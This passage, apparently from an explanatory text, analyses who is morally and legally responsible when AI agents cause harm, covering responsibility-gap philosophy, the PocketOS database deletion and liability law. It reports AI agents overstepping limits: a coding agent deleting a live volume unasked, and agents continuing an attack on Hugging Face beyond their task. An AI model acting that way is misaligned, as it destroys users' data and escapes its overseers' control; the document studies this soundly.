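An investigator may find several causes of a failure, each under a different company's control, without showing that anyone did wrong. For example, a failed login helped cause the PocketOS deletion, but a login can't be morally responsible. People who ask who was responsible may mean any of four things.

- **Causing** a harm means making a difference to whether it happened. Software and bad weather can do this as well as people.
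- **Being answerable** for a harm means having a duty to explain one's part in it. The explanation may turn out to be a good one.
- **Deserving blame** means having done wrong without an adequate excuse, so that criticism or resentment is fair.
- **Owing repair** means having a duty to help put things right.

A person can owe help to those harmed without being at fault for the harm. Crane spent a Saturday reconstructing his customers' bookings. He owed them that help because they paid him to keep their records, and he would have owed it even if the loss had been entirely Railway's fault. Separate rules determine whether anyone has a legal duty to pay.

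### When a person deserves blame

Philosophers traditionally set two conditions for blame, and Matthias relies on both in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The *control condition* requires that the person was able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. The *knowledge condition* requires that she knew the relevant facts about what she was doing, or should have found them out.

Suppose an employee deletes a storage volume because a colleague has assured her that it is empty. She controls her action but does not know its effect, so she has an excuse unless she should have checked. Another employee knows that the volume is live but has no control over what happens, because she cannot stop a script from deleting it.

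*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) lists two further conditions. The person must have contributed to the harm, and must be the kind of being that can bear moral responsibility. Adult humans normally meet the last condition, so it matters mainly when somebody proposes to blame the machine.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, whose manuals give operators control by describing what the machines will do. If a machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle exploded, its maker is.

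This rule does not fit learning machines well. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the system has changed its own settings since it left the factory. The manufacturer also cannot remove all such errors, because the system learns by trial and error.

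*Killer robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to weapons. In Sparrow's example, an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army of its limits, and Sparrow compares blaming them for its choices to blaming parents for what their grown children do. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But Sparrow argues that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence the choice without determining it. The machine itself could be held responsible only if it could be punished, and Sparrow thinks nobody could punish it unless it could suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, whom commanders do not fully control and who do not understand enough to be blamed themselves.

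Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control and knowledge.
2. When a learning machine causes harm through its own choice, nobody involved had enough control over that choice or could have predicted it.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that learning machines do.
5. Somebody ought to be responsible for harm of that kind.
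6. So people must either stop using such machines or change how they assign responsibility.

Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to give up learning machines, and calls for new moral and legal practices. Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical because it would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Both writers describe machines more independent than most current agents. Matthias's lift rewrites its own settings in use, whereas the numbers inside a model usually stay fixed while an agent runs on it. Sparrow's autonomous machine has in some sense chosen its own goals. An agent at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale only has to work without its user's involvement, which doesn't require goals of its own. Current agents are still hard to predict, so the argument needs an answer, but their autonomy alone does not put them beyond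 human control in the way Sparrow means.

### Blame for relying on an unpredictable machine

One answer is that people can deserve blame for an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when it crashes, but she chose to drink and drive. Similarly, someone who gives an agent access to a live database may be unable to predict the command that destroys it, but still know that agents sometimes issue destructive commands. On this view, blame requires control and knowledge, but these can concern the person's earlier choice rather than the machine's final one.

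Matthias mentions that a manufacturer could predict errors statistically, but dismisses this because knowing that 97% of lifts work nearly perfectly does not guarantee that a given lift will. That is true, but blame does not require certainty. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting something important in each task, a company that runs 20,000 tasks a year has about an 86% chance of at least one such deletion. The company can decide whether to keep backups without knowing which task will go wrong. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers.

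Porter develops this answer into a theory of delegation. She traces a harm to the people who delegated the task to the machine, even if they had lost control of it by the time of the harm. These people include whoever puts the machine to work and those who designed and approved it for that work. The harm is *attributable* to them, which makes it fair to assess their conduct. They are also *blameworthy* if they were negligent, ignored moral values when they weighed the risk, or imposed the risk for a purpose that did not justify it.

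In one of Porter's examples, a care home uses robots to help residents stand up. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders for no discernible reason. The developers had worked with physical therapists to make the robot safe. According to Porter, the manager and the developers would still have to answer for the injury, but they would not deserve blame if they had weighed the risk properly and the benefits justified it.

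So a gap in *blame* can remain after a careful decision. It is much smaller than the gap Matthias describes, and it resembles the one left when a patient dies despite a surgeon's care.

### Control from a distance

Other philosophers dispute the claim that nobody had control. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts unwarranted harm, and that being in command can make them responsible for it. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), treats self-driving cars and military robots as collaborating with people who supervise them. To decide who is responsible, he therefore looks for whoever sets the machine's goals and can stop or update it.

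OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point in their long-running attack on Hugging Face if it had known they were behind it, so whether it deserves blame for the delay depends on what it should have known. The agents' activity had caused an outage a week earlier, so the company at least had reason to watch them closely.

At PocketOS, people could have controlled the deletion only before it began, through decisions about tokens, approvals and delays. That makes Nyholm's and Himmelreich's replies hard to distinguish from the view that people are to blame for what they chose to rely on.

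### One gap or several

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the responsibility gap is four problems rather than one, and that fixing one may leave the others open. The table summarizes their definitions, and its last two columns apply them to agents.

| Gap | What is missing | How an agent could contribute | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
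| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame | Each company could not reasonably have predicted what the combination would do | Agreeing beforehand who checks which risk |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their conduct to each other | A programmer cannot tell a customer why "her" code deleted an order | Logs, and time to read them |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to the public | A benefits office relies on a private firm's agent | Public access to the rules and records |
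| Active responsibility | People who notice their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers look only at how many tasks the agent completes | Giving a named person authority to delay a launch |

Even if an AI company makes its model's reasoning easy to read, a benefits office using the model may have nobody with a duty to explain a refusal. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the hope that better technology will be enough as a form of "solutionism", and they criticise relying on new legal rules alone for the same reason. They propose designing the whole system of people and machines so that it responds to human reasons and suits human abilities.

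They also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. Large organisations have long caused harm through many small contributions, none of which seems bad enough to deserve serious blame. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*, and AI makes it more opaque.

### Doubts about whether the gap matters

Daniel Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the responsibility gap because he sees holding people responsible as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also argues that autonomous AI causes no gap. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), more cautiously argues that believers in the gap have not made clear when it occurs, and then asks why it would be bad if it did.

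His second question concerns the premise that somebody ought to be responsible. Sparrow answers that killing people in war without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin. This argument is much weaker for a lost database, whose owner mainly wants it back. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a more practical argument, which applies to both cases, that people who can always escape blame have less incentive to be careful. A company could supply that incentive in other ways, such as by promising compensation.

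John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He means gaps that arise when every option sacrifices something important and the choice weighs heavily on whoever makes it. Few agent failures involve such a choice. The PocketOS agent could have asked a question, which would have taken a minute or two of its user's time.

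### Taking responsibility without fault

A person can also agree to be responsible before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could accept responsibility for a machine's behaviour, including behaviour she could not predict, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. They accept that no one may have had control over the machine, but deny that this has to leave no one responsible.

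The agreement answers part of Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the officer knew what she was accepting. But it can't make her guilty of a choice she did not make. It is a better basis for duties to explain and repair than for blame. A company could name an executive who must answer to anyone its agents harm, and give her the authority and budget to address the harm. The same arrangement would be unfair to a junior engineer who had to sign to keep his job.

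### When blame lands on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the wrong person will take the blame, whereas philosophers worry that nobody will. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes how people blame a human operator who had little power to prevent the failure. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

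One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft with confusing instruments. They made serious mistakes, but years of flying with automation had given them little practice at this kind of flying, and public discussion of "pilot error" tended to leave that out.

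The approver at level 4 of Feng and colleagues' scale is in a similar position. Suppose an agent had asked a PocketOS employee to approve the command "volumeDelete", followed by a string of letters and numbers, and she had clicked yes. The log would show that a human authorised the deletion, but not that she had no practical way to tell which database the string referred to. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that time limits and quotas push professionals who review AI output into checking only whether it looks right. If a company sets a quota that makes careful review impossible, it deserves more of the blame for the errors the reviewer misses than the reviewer does.

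An experiment on self-driving cars suggests that the public makes this mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to allocate blame for hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who steered, and a secondary driver, who could override the steering. The researchers varied which was a human and which was a machine. When the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly took over, only the secondary driver had made an error, and people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, both had made an error, and people blamed the machine less than the human.

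*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) cites studies in which people generally blamed AI agents more than humans for similar behaviour. This is compatible with the car experiment, because those studies compared a machine with a human who separately did the same thing, while the car experiment divided blame between a machine and a human who failed together. Most agent failures are shared in this way, so the car experiment is probably the better guide, although its participants judged imaginary crashes rather than lost data.

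Before blaming an operator who approved a harmful command, a deployer can ask what she could see, how long she had to decide, and what would have happened to her if she had often refused commands. If another competent person in her place would probably have approved the same command, blaming her will not prevent the next failure.

### Whether the agent itself can be responsible

The gap argument also assumes that the machine cannot deserve blame. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders partly challenge this assumption in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules that govern those changes. They count it as a *moral* agent if it can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind or feelings. On their view, such an agent can be morally *accountable*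 as the source of the harm without being *responsible* in the sense that would justify blame.

By this standard, the PocketOS agent may well have been accountable, since it chose the command, and adapting to the failed login arguably counts as changing its rules. That gives people a reason to correct or withdraw it. But Floridi and Sanders's accountability does not require the ability to explain one's actions truthfully, which most people want from whoever is answerable, and the agent's "confession" was a poor substitute for such an explanation. Calling the agent accountable therefore mostly identifies which part of the system needs changing, which an investigator would want to know anyway.

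Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), compares AI systems with companies. A company has no brain, yet people say it wants things and blame it when it pollutes a river. In earlier work on groups, List and Philip Pettit proposed three conditions under which an agent is fit to be held responsible. The agent must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it chooses. List argues that an AI system could in principle meet these conditions. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents or somebody else has agreed to accept liability.

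Current agents do better on these conditions than one might expect. The PocketOS agent could have asked instead of deleting the volume, and it could describe what was wrong with deleting, at least when Crane questioned it afterwards. It is less clear whether such judgements control what agents do. During the attack on Hugging Face, many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task and continued, while at least one refused. An investigator could test this by replaying a failure with stronger moral reasons against the action, such as a note that patients depend on the database. If the agent's behaviour hardly changed, it would be hard to argue that its moral judgement controlled what it did.

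The comparison between an agent and a company is weakest after a failure. A company that people blame can apologise, pay compensation and dismiss a manager, and its staff can remember the episode for years. A single run of an agent ends, and its developer or deployer usually makes any changes that affect the next run.

### Agency that humans share

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, accept that machines contribute to actions but hold only people responsible. In their example, Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced its emissions until the test was over. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Management wanted a car that would pass the test, engineers designed a way to cheat, and the software carried it out. Johnson and Verdicchio call this three-part combination *triadic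 agency*. They argue that only the people could be responsible for the fraud because only they had intentions.

Next they imagine that Volkswagen has replaced its engineers with an AI, which invents the same trick after managers ask it to pass the test cheaply. They look first at what the managers were thinking when delegating the goal, and then at the people who built the AI. Either group might have been negligent if it never asked whether the AI's solutions would be legal.

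Johnson and Verdicchio hold only humans responsible because doing so motivates people to prevent harm, and they think responsibility belongs with those who can prevent it. This is persuasive for now, but it would also support holding an AI responsible if doing so reliably improved its behaviour. They also rely on the claim that computation is different in kind from intention, and concede they have no decisive evidence for it. Porter is probably right that only humans are responsible because of what machines are like now, and that this could change.

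In the PocketOS case, their triangle helps an investigator look beyond the agent to Crane, who commissioned the work, and to Anysphere and Anthropic, which built the agent. It leaves out Railway, a tool provider that neither set the goal nor designed the agent. The analysis should include tool providers too.

### Whether optimising systems can respond to norms

Sarma offers a stronger reason to exclude machines. She argues that anything governed by norms must meet two conditions. The first, *incommensurability*, is that it must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit can outweigh them. The second, *apophatic responsiveness*, is that it must be able to halt when it approaches such a boundary because continuing is forbidden, rather than because halting scores better.

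Developers train many language models with human feedback, which a second model converts into a single score. Sarma argues that this makes every value tradeable. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Training a model to refuse harmful requests only adds a large penalty for complying, and she thinks "jailbreaks" work by making compliance score higher. A filter outside the model can block an output, but in her view this only manages the tool from outside, without making it respond to the norm.

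The argument conflates how developers train a model with how the model works afterwards. Training may use a single score, but the finished model does not normally calculate that score when it picks its next word. Evolution also selected humans by something close to a single measure, success in reproducing, and produced people who keep promises even when doing so is against their interests. So training a model on a single score does not show that the model can only trade one value against another.

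Her conditions may also be too strict. Many people would break a promise under enough pressure, yet they remain responsible. Sarma holds that outside observers can establish that an agent lacks the capacity, but can never conclusively establish that it has it. An agent's refusal to join an attack would therefore never prove that it has the capacity.

She makes a stronger case when she warns deployers not to rely on a model to stay within its limits. Crane reached a similar conclusion without a philosophical argument: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

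None of this is a good reason to blame a current agent instead of a person. Blaming the agent as well would not reduce the blame the people deserve, just as two burglars who rob a house together are not each half as guilty as one who robs it alone.

### Questions for each party

After a failure, each person or company involved should answer the same questions.

1. What did you do, or fail to do, that made a difference?
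2. What could you have done instead, and how much would it have cost?
3. What did you know at the time, and what should you have found out?
4. Did the purpose justify the risk to the people who might be harmed?
5. What can you explain to those people now, and what do you owe them even if you were not at fault?

The table applies the questions about control and knowledge to PocketOS. Much of the evidence comes from Crane, who had a stake in the answers.

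| Party | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | It could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and recent backups somewhere else. | Crane did not know what the token allowed, and says Railway gave no warning. Railway's documentation did say that wiping a volume deletes its backups. |
| Anysphere | It could have made Cursor stop for approval. | Crane says it advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and that a team member had admitted a "critical bug" in a related safeguard in December 2025. |
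| Anthropic | It could perhaps have trained the model to ask more often. | Public accounts do not show what its tests had found. |
| Railway | It could have delayed deletions through its API, as its dashboard already did. | Another customer had lost a volume through the API 11 days earlier. Crane says Railway was promoting a service for connecting agents to its platform the day before the deletion. |

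On this evidence, the case for blaming Railway is the clearest. It controlled the safeguard, had already built one like it, and had reason to expect agents to use the API. Anysphere's responsibility depends on whether its advertised guardrails should have covered this command, and it has not given a public account. Crane has a fair excuse for misunderstanding the token, because Abdelwahab concedes that the choice of scope was not obvious. His excuse for the backups is weaker, because a business that other businesses depend on should know where the only recent copy of its data is. In his summary, Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the "backup-architecture" without mentioning the choice of where to keep that copy.

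Blaming a company does not settle whether anyone inside it deserves blame. The Railway employee who answered the earlier customer knew about the danger but may not have had the authority to change the API. Cooper, the chief executive, had the authority, but his first reply to Crane suggests he did not know about the danger. Each may have an excuse that the company lacks, because it was Railway's job to get news of the danger to someone who could act on it.

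## Deciding who is liable in law

PocketOS might lose a lawsuit against Railway even though Railway may deserve the most blame for the PocketOS deletion. A claimant has to prove every element of a recognised ground of liability. Some grounds do not cover lost data or lost profits, however careless the defendant was, while others make a company liable even if it did nothing wrong.

Firms that deal with each other usually have a contract that governs much of any dispute between them. The grounds below therefore matter most to people who have no contract with the company they want to sue, such as the car-rental businesses that lost their bookings on Railway's servers.

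### Negligence

Someone suing for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused them a foreseeable loss of a kind that courts compensate.

American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if its cost (*B*) is less than the probability of harm without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of that harm (*L*). Suppose that delaying deletions through an API would cost a provider $50,000, and that without the delay there is a 5% chance of accidental deletions costing customers $2 million. The expected harm is $100,000, so leaving out the delay would be careless. These figures are invented, but the earlier loss of a customer's volume on 13 April gave Railway a reason to raise its own estimate of *P*.

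A company can't always excuse itself by showing that its competitors were just as careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

An AI agent cannot be negligent in law, so a claimant cannot succeed in negligence just by showing that it acted badly. She must identify a careless decision by the developer, deployer or tool provider, and the evidence is probably held by a company she has never dealt with.

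Foreseeability is less of an obstacle to liability than Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines suggests, because courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact sequence of events.

A bigger obstacle is that many American courts refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses, meaning those that do not follow from an injury or damage to the claimant's property. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income, and in 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that they could not recover it in negligence. The car-rental businesses would face the same objection if they sued Railway or Anthropic. PocketOS could reply that the database was its property, but American courts disagree about whether data count as property for this purpose.

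### Defective products

Product liability focuses more on the product a company sold than on the company's conduct. The main summary of American product liability law is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics. It is not binding, but many courts follow it. It distinguishes three kinds of defect.

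- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's intended design. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care. This rarely fits an agent, because every copy of a model contains the same numbers.
- A **design defect** exists if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A claimant could propose a version of Cursor that stops before every deletion, and use a replay to show how much damage the change prevents.
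- A **warning defect** exists if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk. But a warning does not excuse an unsafe design that the maker could reasonably have improved.

Proving a design defect is often close to proving negligence, because both require showing that the company should have taken a precaution it didn't take. Claimants must also persuade the court that software is a product. The *Restatement* defines products mainly as tangible goods, but includes other things if they are distributed and used similarly enough. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

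Florida has since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on grounds that include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That case also concerns a chatbot, but a ruling for the state would help people injured by an agent. It might not help a company that lost bookings, because the *Restatement* generally excludes purely financial loss here too.

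### Inferring a defect from the failure

Sometimes a product fails so plainly that a claimant should not have to explain what was wrong with it. Section 3 of the *Restatement* contains the American **malfunction doctrine**, which allows a court to infer a defect from the failure itself if two conditions hold:

1. The incident was of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a product defect.
2. In this particular case, it was not *solely* the result of causes other than a defect that existed when the product was sold.

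If a nearly new blender shatters while its owner makes a milkshake, a jury may infer a defect even if nobody can identify a flaw in the glass. The inference is weaker if the blender is ten years old or somebody has dropped it. This rule grew out of a similar one in negligence, which an English court applied in 1863 after a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The product version does not require the claimant to show that anyone was careless.

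Courts have used similar reasoning for software. In 2013 a federal judge in California let a claim against Toyota go to trial over a Camry that had allegedly accelerated by itself. The claimant's experts suspected the throttle software but could not identify the precise fault or reproduce it.

This seems well suited to agents, because investigators may never find a particular mistake in a trained model. But the first condition requires knowing something about why such incidents usually happen. Few things can make a blender shatter, whereas an agent can delete a database because of its training, its user's instructions, a misleading file name or an attacker. Agents are also new, so courts have little experience of what "ordinarily" causes their failures.

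The word "solely" makes the second condition easier for the claimant to meet. PocketOS's overly powerful token contributed to the loss, but that does not prevent the inference if a defect in the agent contributed too. She still has to offer evidence against explanations that leave out the agent. The replay method would help her do this, because if comparable agents almost never attempt the deletion with the same token and instructions, the token alone is a poor explanation.

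PocketOS would have a reasonable argument against Anysphere on these facts, since few people expect a coding agent to delete live storage over a failed login. Its argument against Railway would be much weaker, because Railway's API carried out a valid command as designed. PocketOS would need to argue that the design itself was defective and point to the dashboard's 48-hour delay as the alternative.

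### The European Union's product liability directive

European Union law resolves several of these uncertainties. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It originally covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old rules covered products from before that date, so neither covered products launched on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

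Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, this covers AI systems and applies whether a program is on the user's own device or accessed through the cloud. The recitals also state that information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

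A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent that merely fails to finish its work is not defective for that reason, because the test is safety rather than fitness for use. In Floridi and colleagues' terms, misfunctions are more relevant than dysfunctions. The recitals also cover learning systems. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. A better product on the market does not by itself prove a defect, so a claimant could use a comparison with a safer agent as evidence but would need something more.

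The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Several rules make this easier:

- **Disclosure.** If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the purpose. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Missing safety features.** The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The recitals give the example of a product that cannot keep logs required by law.
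- **Obvious malfunction.** The same presumption applies if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is *likely*. The court then presumes it.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions, but they are still stronger than the American doctrine, which allows a jury to infer a defect without requiring it to.

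The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. Such a bottle is clearly defective, but a developer will often dispute that its agent was. If an agent deletes a user's family photos when she asks for a weather forecast, that should count as an obvious malfunction. It might not if she had asked the agent to free some space, because that task involves deleting files. The rule on excessive difficulty is probably more useful when the malfunction is disputed. The recitals list machine learning as a source of complexity, and do not require the claimant to explain how the AI system's features make her case hard to prove.

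A claimant can sue the manufacturer of the whole product, the manufacturer of a defective component, or both. If she sued over an agent like Cursor, Anysphere would be the product's manufacturer and Anthropic, which makes the model, arguably a component manufacturer. Anthropic could escape liability by proving that the fault lay in Anysphere's design or instructions. Either company could also use the "development risk" defence, by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew, so the defence is difficult for a developer whose agents fail in a way that researchers have already described.

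### Whether PocketOS could use the directive

Suppose PocketOS were in the European Union and the deletion happened in 2027, with a version of Cursor launched after the new rules took effect. PocketOS still could not claim under the directive, which compensates only "natural persons", meaning human beings, not companies. The table shows whether other people could claim.

| Claimant | Loss | Likely result |
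|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Bookings, and the work of restoring them | No claim, because it is a company |
| A founder who runs the same business in her own name | The same | No claim, because she used the data professionally |
| A traveller whose booking disappeared | The extra cost of another car | No claim, because the loss is purely financial |
| A freelancer whose client list was also her personal address book | The list | No claim, because the exclusion covers data with mixed uses |
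| A home user whose agent deleted her family photos | The cost of recovering them | A possible claim against the makers of the agent and model |

The freelancer's position is odd because the directive does cover mixed-use property. If an agent destroyed the laptop she used for both work and holidays, she could claim for the laptop but not for the address book on it. According to the recitals, the stricter rule for data is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

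The home user would have no material loss if she could restore the photos from a backup at no cost. For the same reason, even if companies could sue, PocketOS would probably have lost most of its claim for the data when Railway recovered it.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 for claims based on fault, might have helped businesses more. Unlike the product rules, it would have covered companies as victims. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company in PocketOS's position therefore has to rely on its contracts and on national law, which the product rules leave in place.

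### Responsibility for those who act on one's behalf

An employer is generally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*. If a PocketOS employee had carelessly deleted another company's database as part of her job, the victim could have sued PocketOS without proving that its managers did anything wrong.

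Agency law has a related rule for people who represent others. For example, a company is bound by a contract that its authorised representative signs. The law calls such a representative an "agent", but the term does not cover AI agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A claimant therefore can't simply argue that the software was negligent and its deployer must pay. She has to treat what the software did as the deployer's own conduct, and two cases show when courts have done something similar.

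In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's mistake. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, although another page on the site said the airline did not give it after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

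People often cite the Air Canada decision as evidence that companies are responsible for their AI, and it does show that calling the software a separate entity is a bad defence. But the tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It found that Air Canada itself had been negligent, so the decision does not establish that companies are vicariously liable for software. The tribunal also did not consider a system that takes actions of its own.

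In *Mobley v. Workday*, the defendant is the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and every one rejected him. He sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to continue on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly given it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. She saw no reason to treat a rejection by software differently from one by a person. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim.

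The judge did not decide that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The "agent" in her ruling is Workday itself, not its software. The ruling depends on American employment statutes that cover an employer's agents, so it offers little help to someone whose database an AI agent has deleted. But it shows that developers who sell a tool to a deployer may still face claims from the people the deployer uses it on.

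### Strict liability for dangerous activities

A few activities, such as blasting with explosives, are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for the resulting harm, even if they were careful. American courts generally apply this rule only when the activity is not in common use and poses a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Coding agents meet neither condition for strict liability, because they typically damage data and many firms use them. The case is stronger for a developer that tests unusually capable hacking agents, since few companies do so. But the attack on Hugging Face caused no physical injury, and better isolation might well have prevented it. Strict liability is meant for risks that remain after such precautions. Imposing it would be more plausible if an escaped agent disabled a hospital.

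### Computer misuse and the requirement of intent

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) sets out what a company must prove when it sues over information taken from its computers. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information by doing so. The computer must be "protected", which includes any computer used in interstate commerce, and the loss must reach $5,000 within a year.

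The case concerned Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser on her computer communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the site. A label in the browser's requests would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent, but Perplexity declined to include one.

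In March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the agent. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard* (2026) explains that the order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. His colleague John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia.

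On 4 August the appeal court lifted the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. Judge Smith reasoned that "whoever" means a person, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the help of a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win.

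Earlier cases supported different answers. The same court had held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, but had simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers. In another case, a district judge had cleared a browser extension, but that extension passively collected data Facebook had already sent to its users, and the Assistant does more than that. The judges resolved the doubt in Perplexity's favour partly because the CFAA is a criminal law. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that they feared a broad reading would expose ordinary users of AI browsers to prosecution.

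The ruling leaves a lot undecided because it concerned a temporary order and Amazon's chances of success, not a final verdict. Ropes & Gray stress that the ruling depends on how Comet works, and quote the court as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Amazon can still try to enforce its terms of service as a contract, which can succeed where a CFAA claim fails. The data company hiQ won an appeal over the CFAA against LinkedIn, but later agreed to a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

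The appeal court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), but the case continues. On 1 December, a judge removed parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit and allowed its claims about iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). This means only that the claims are legally possible, as nobody has yet proved the facts.

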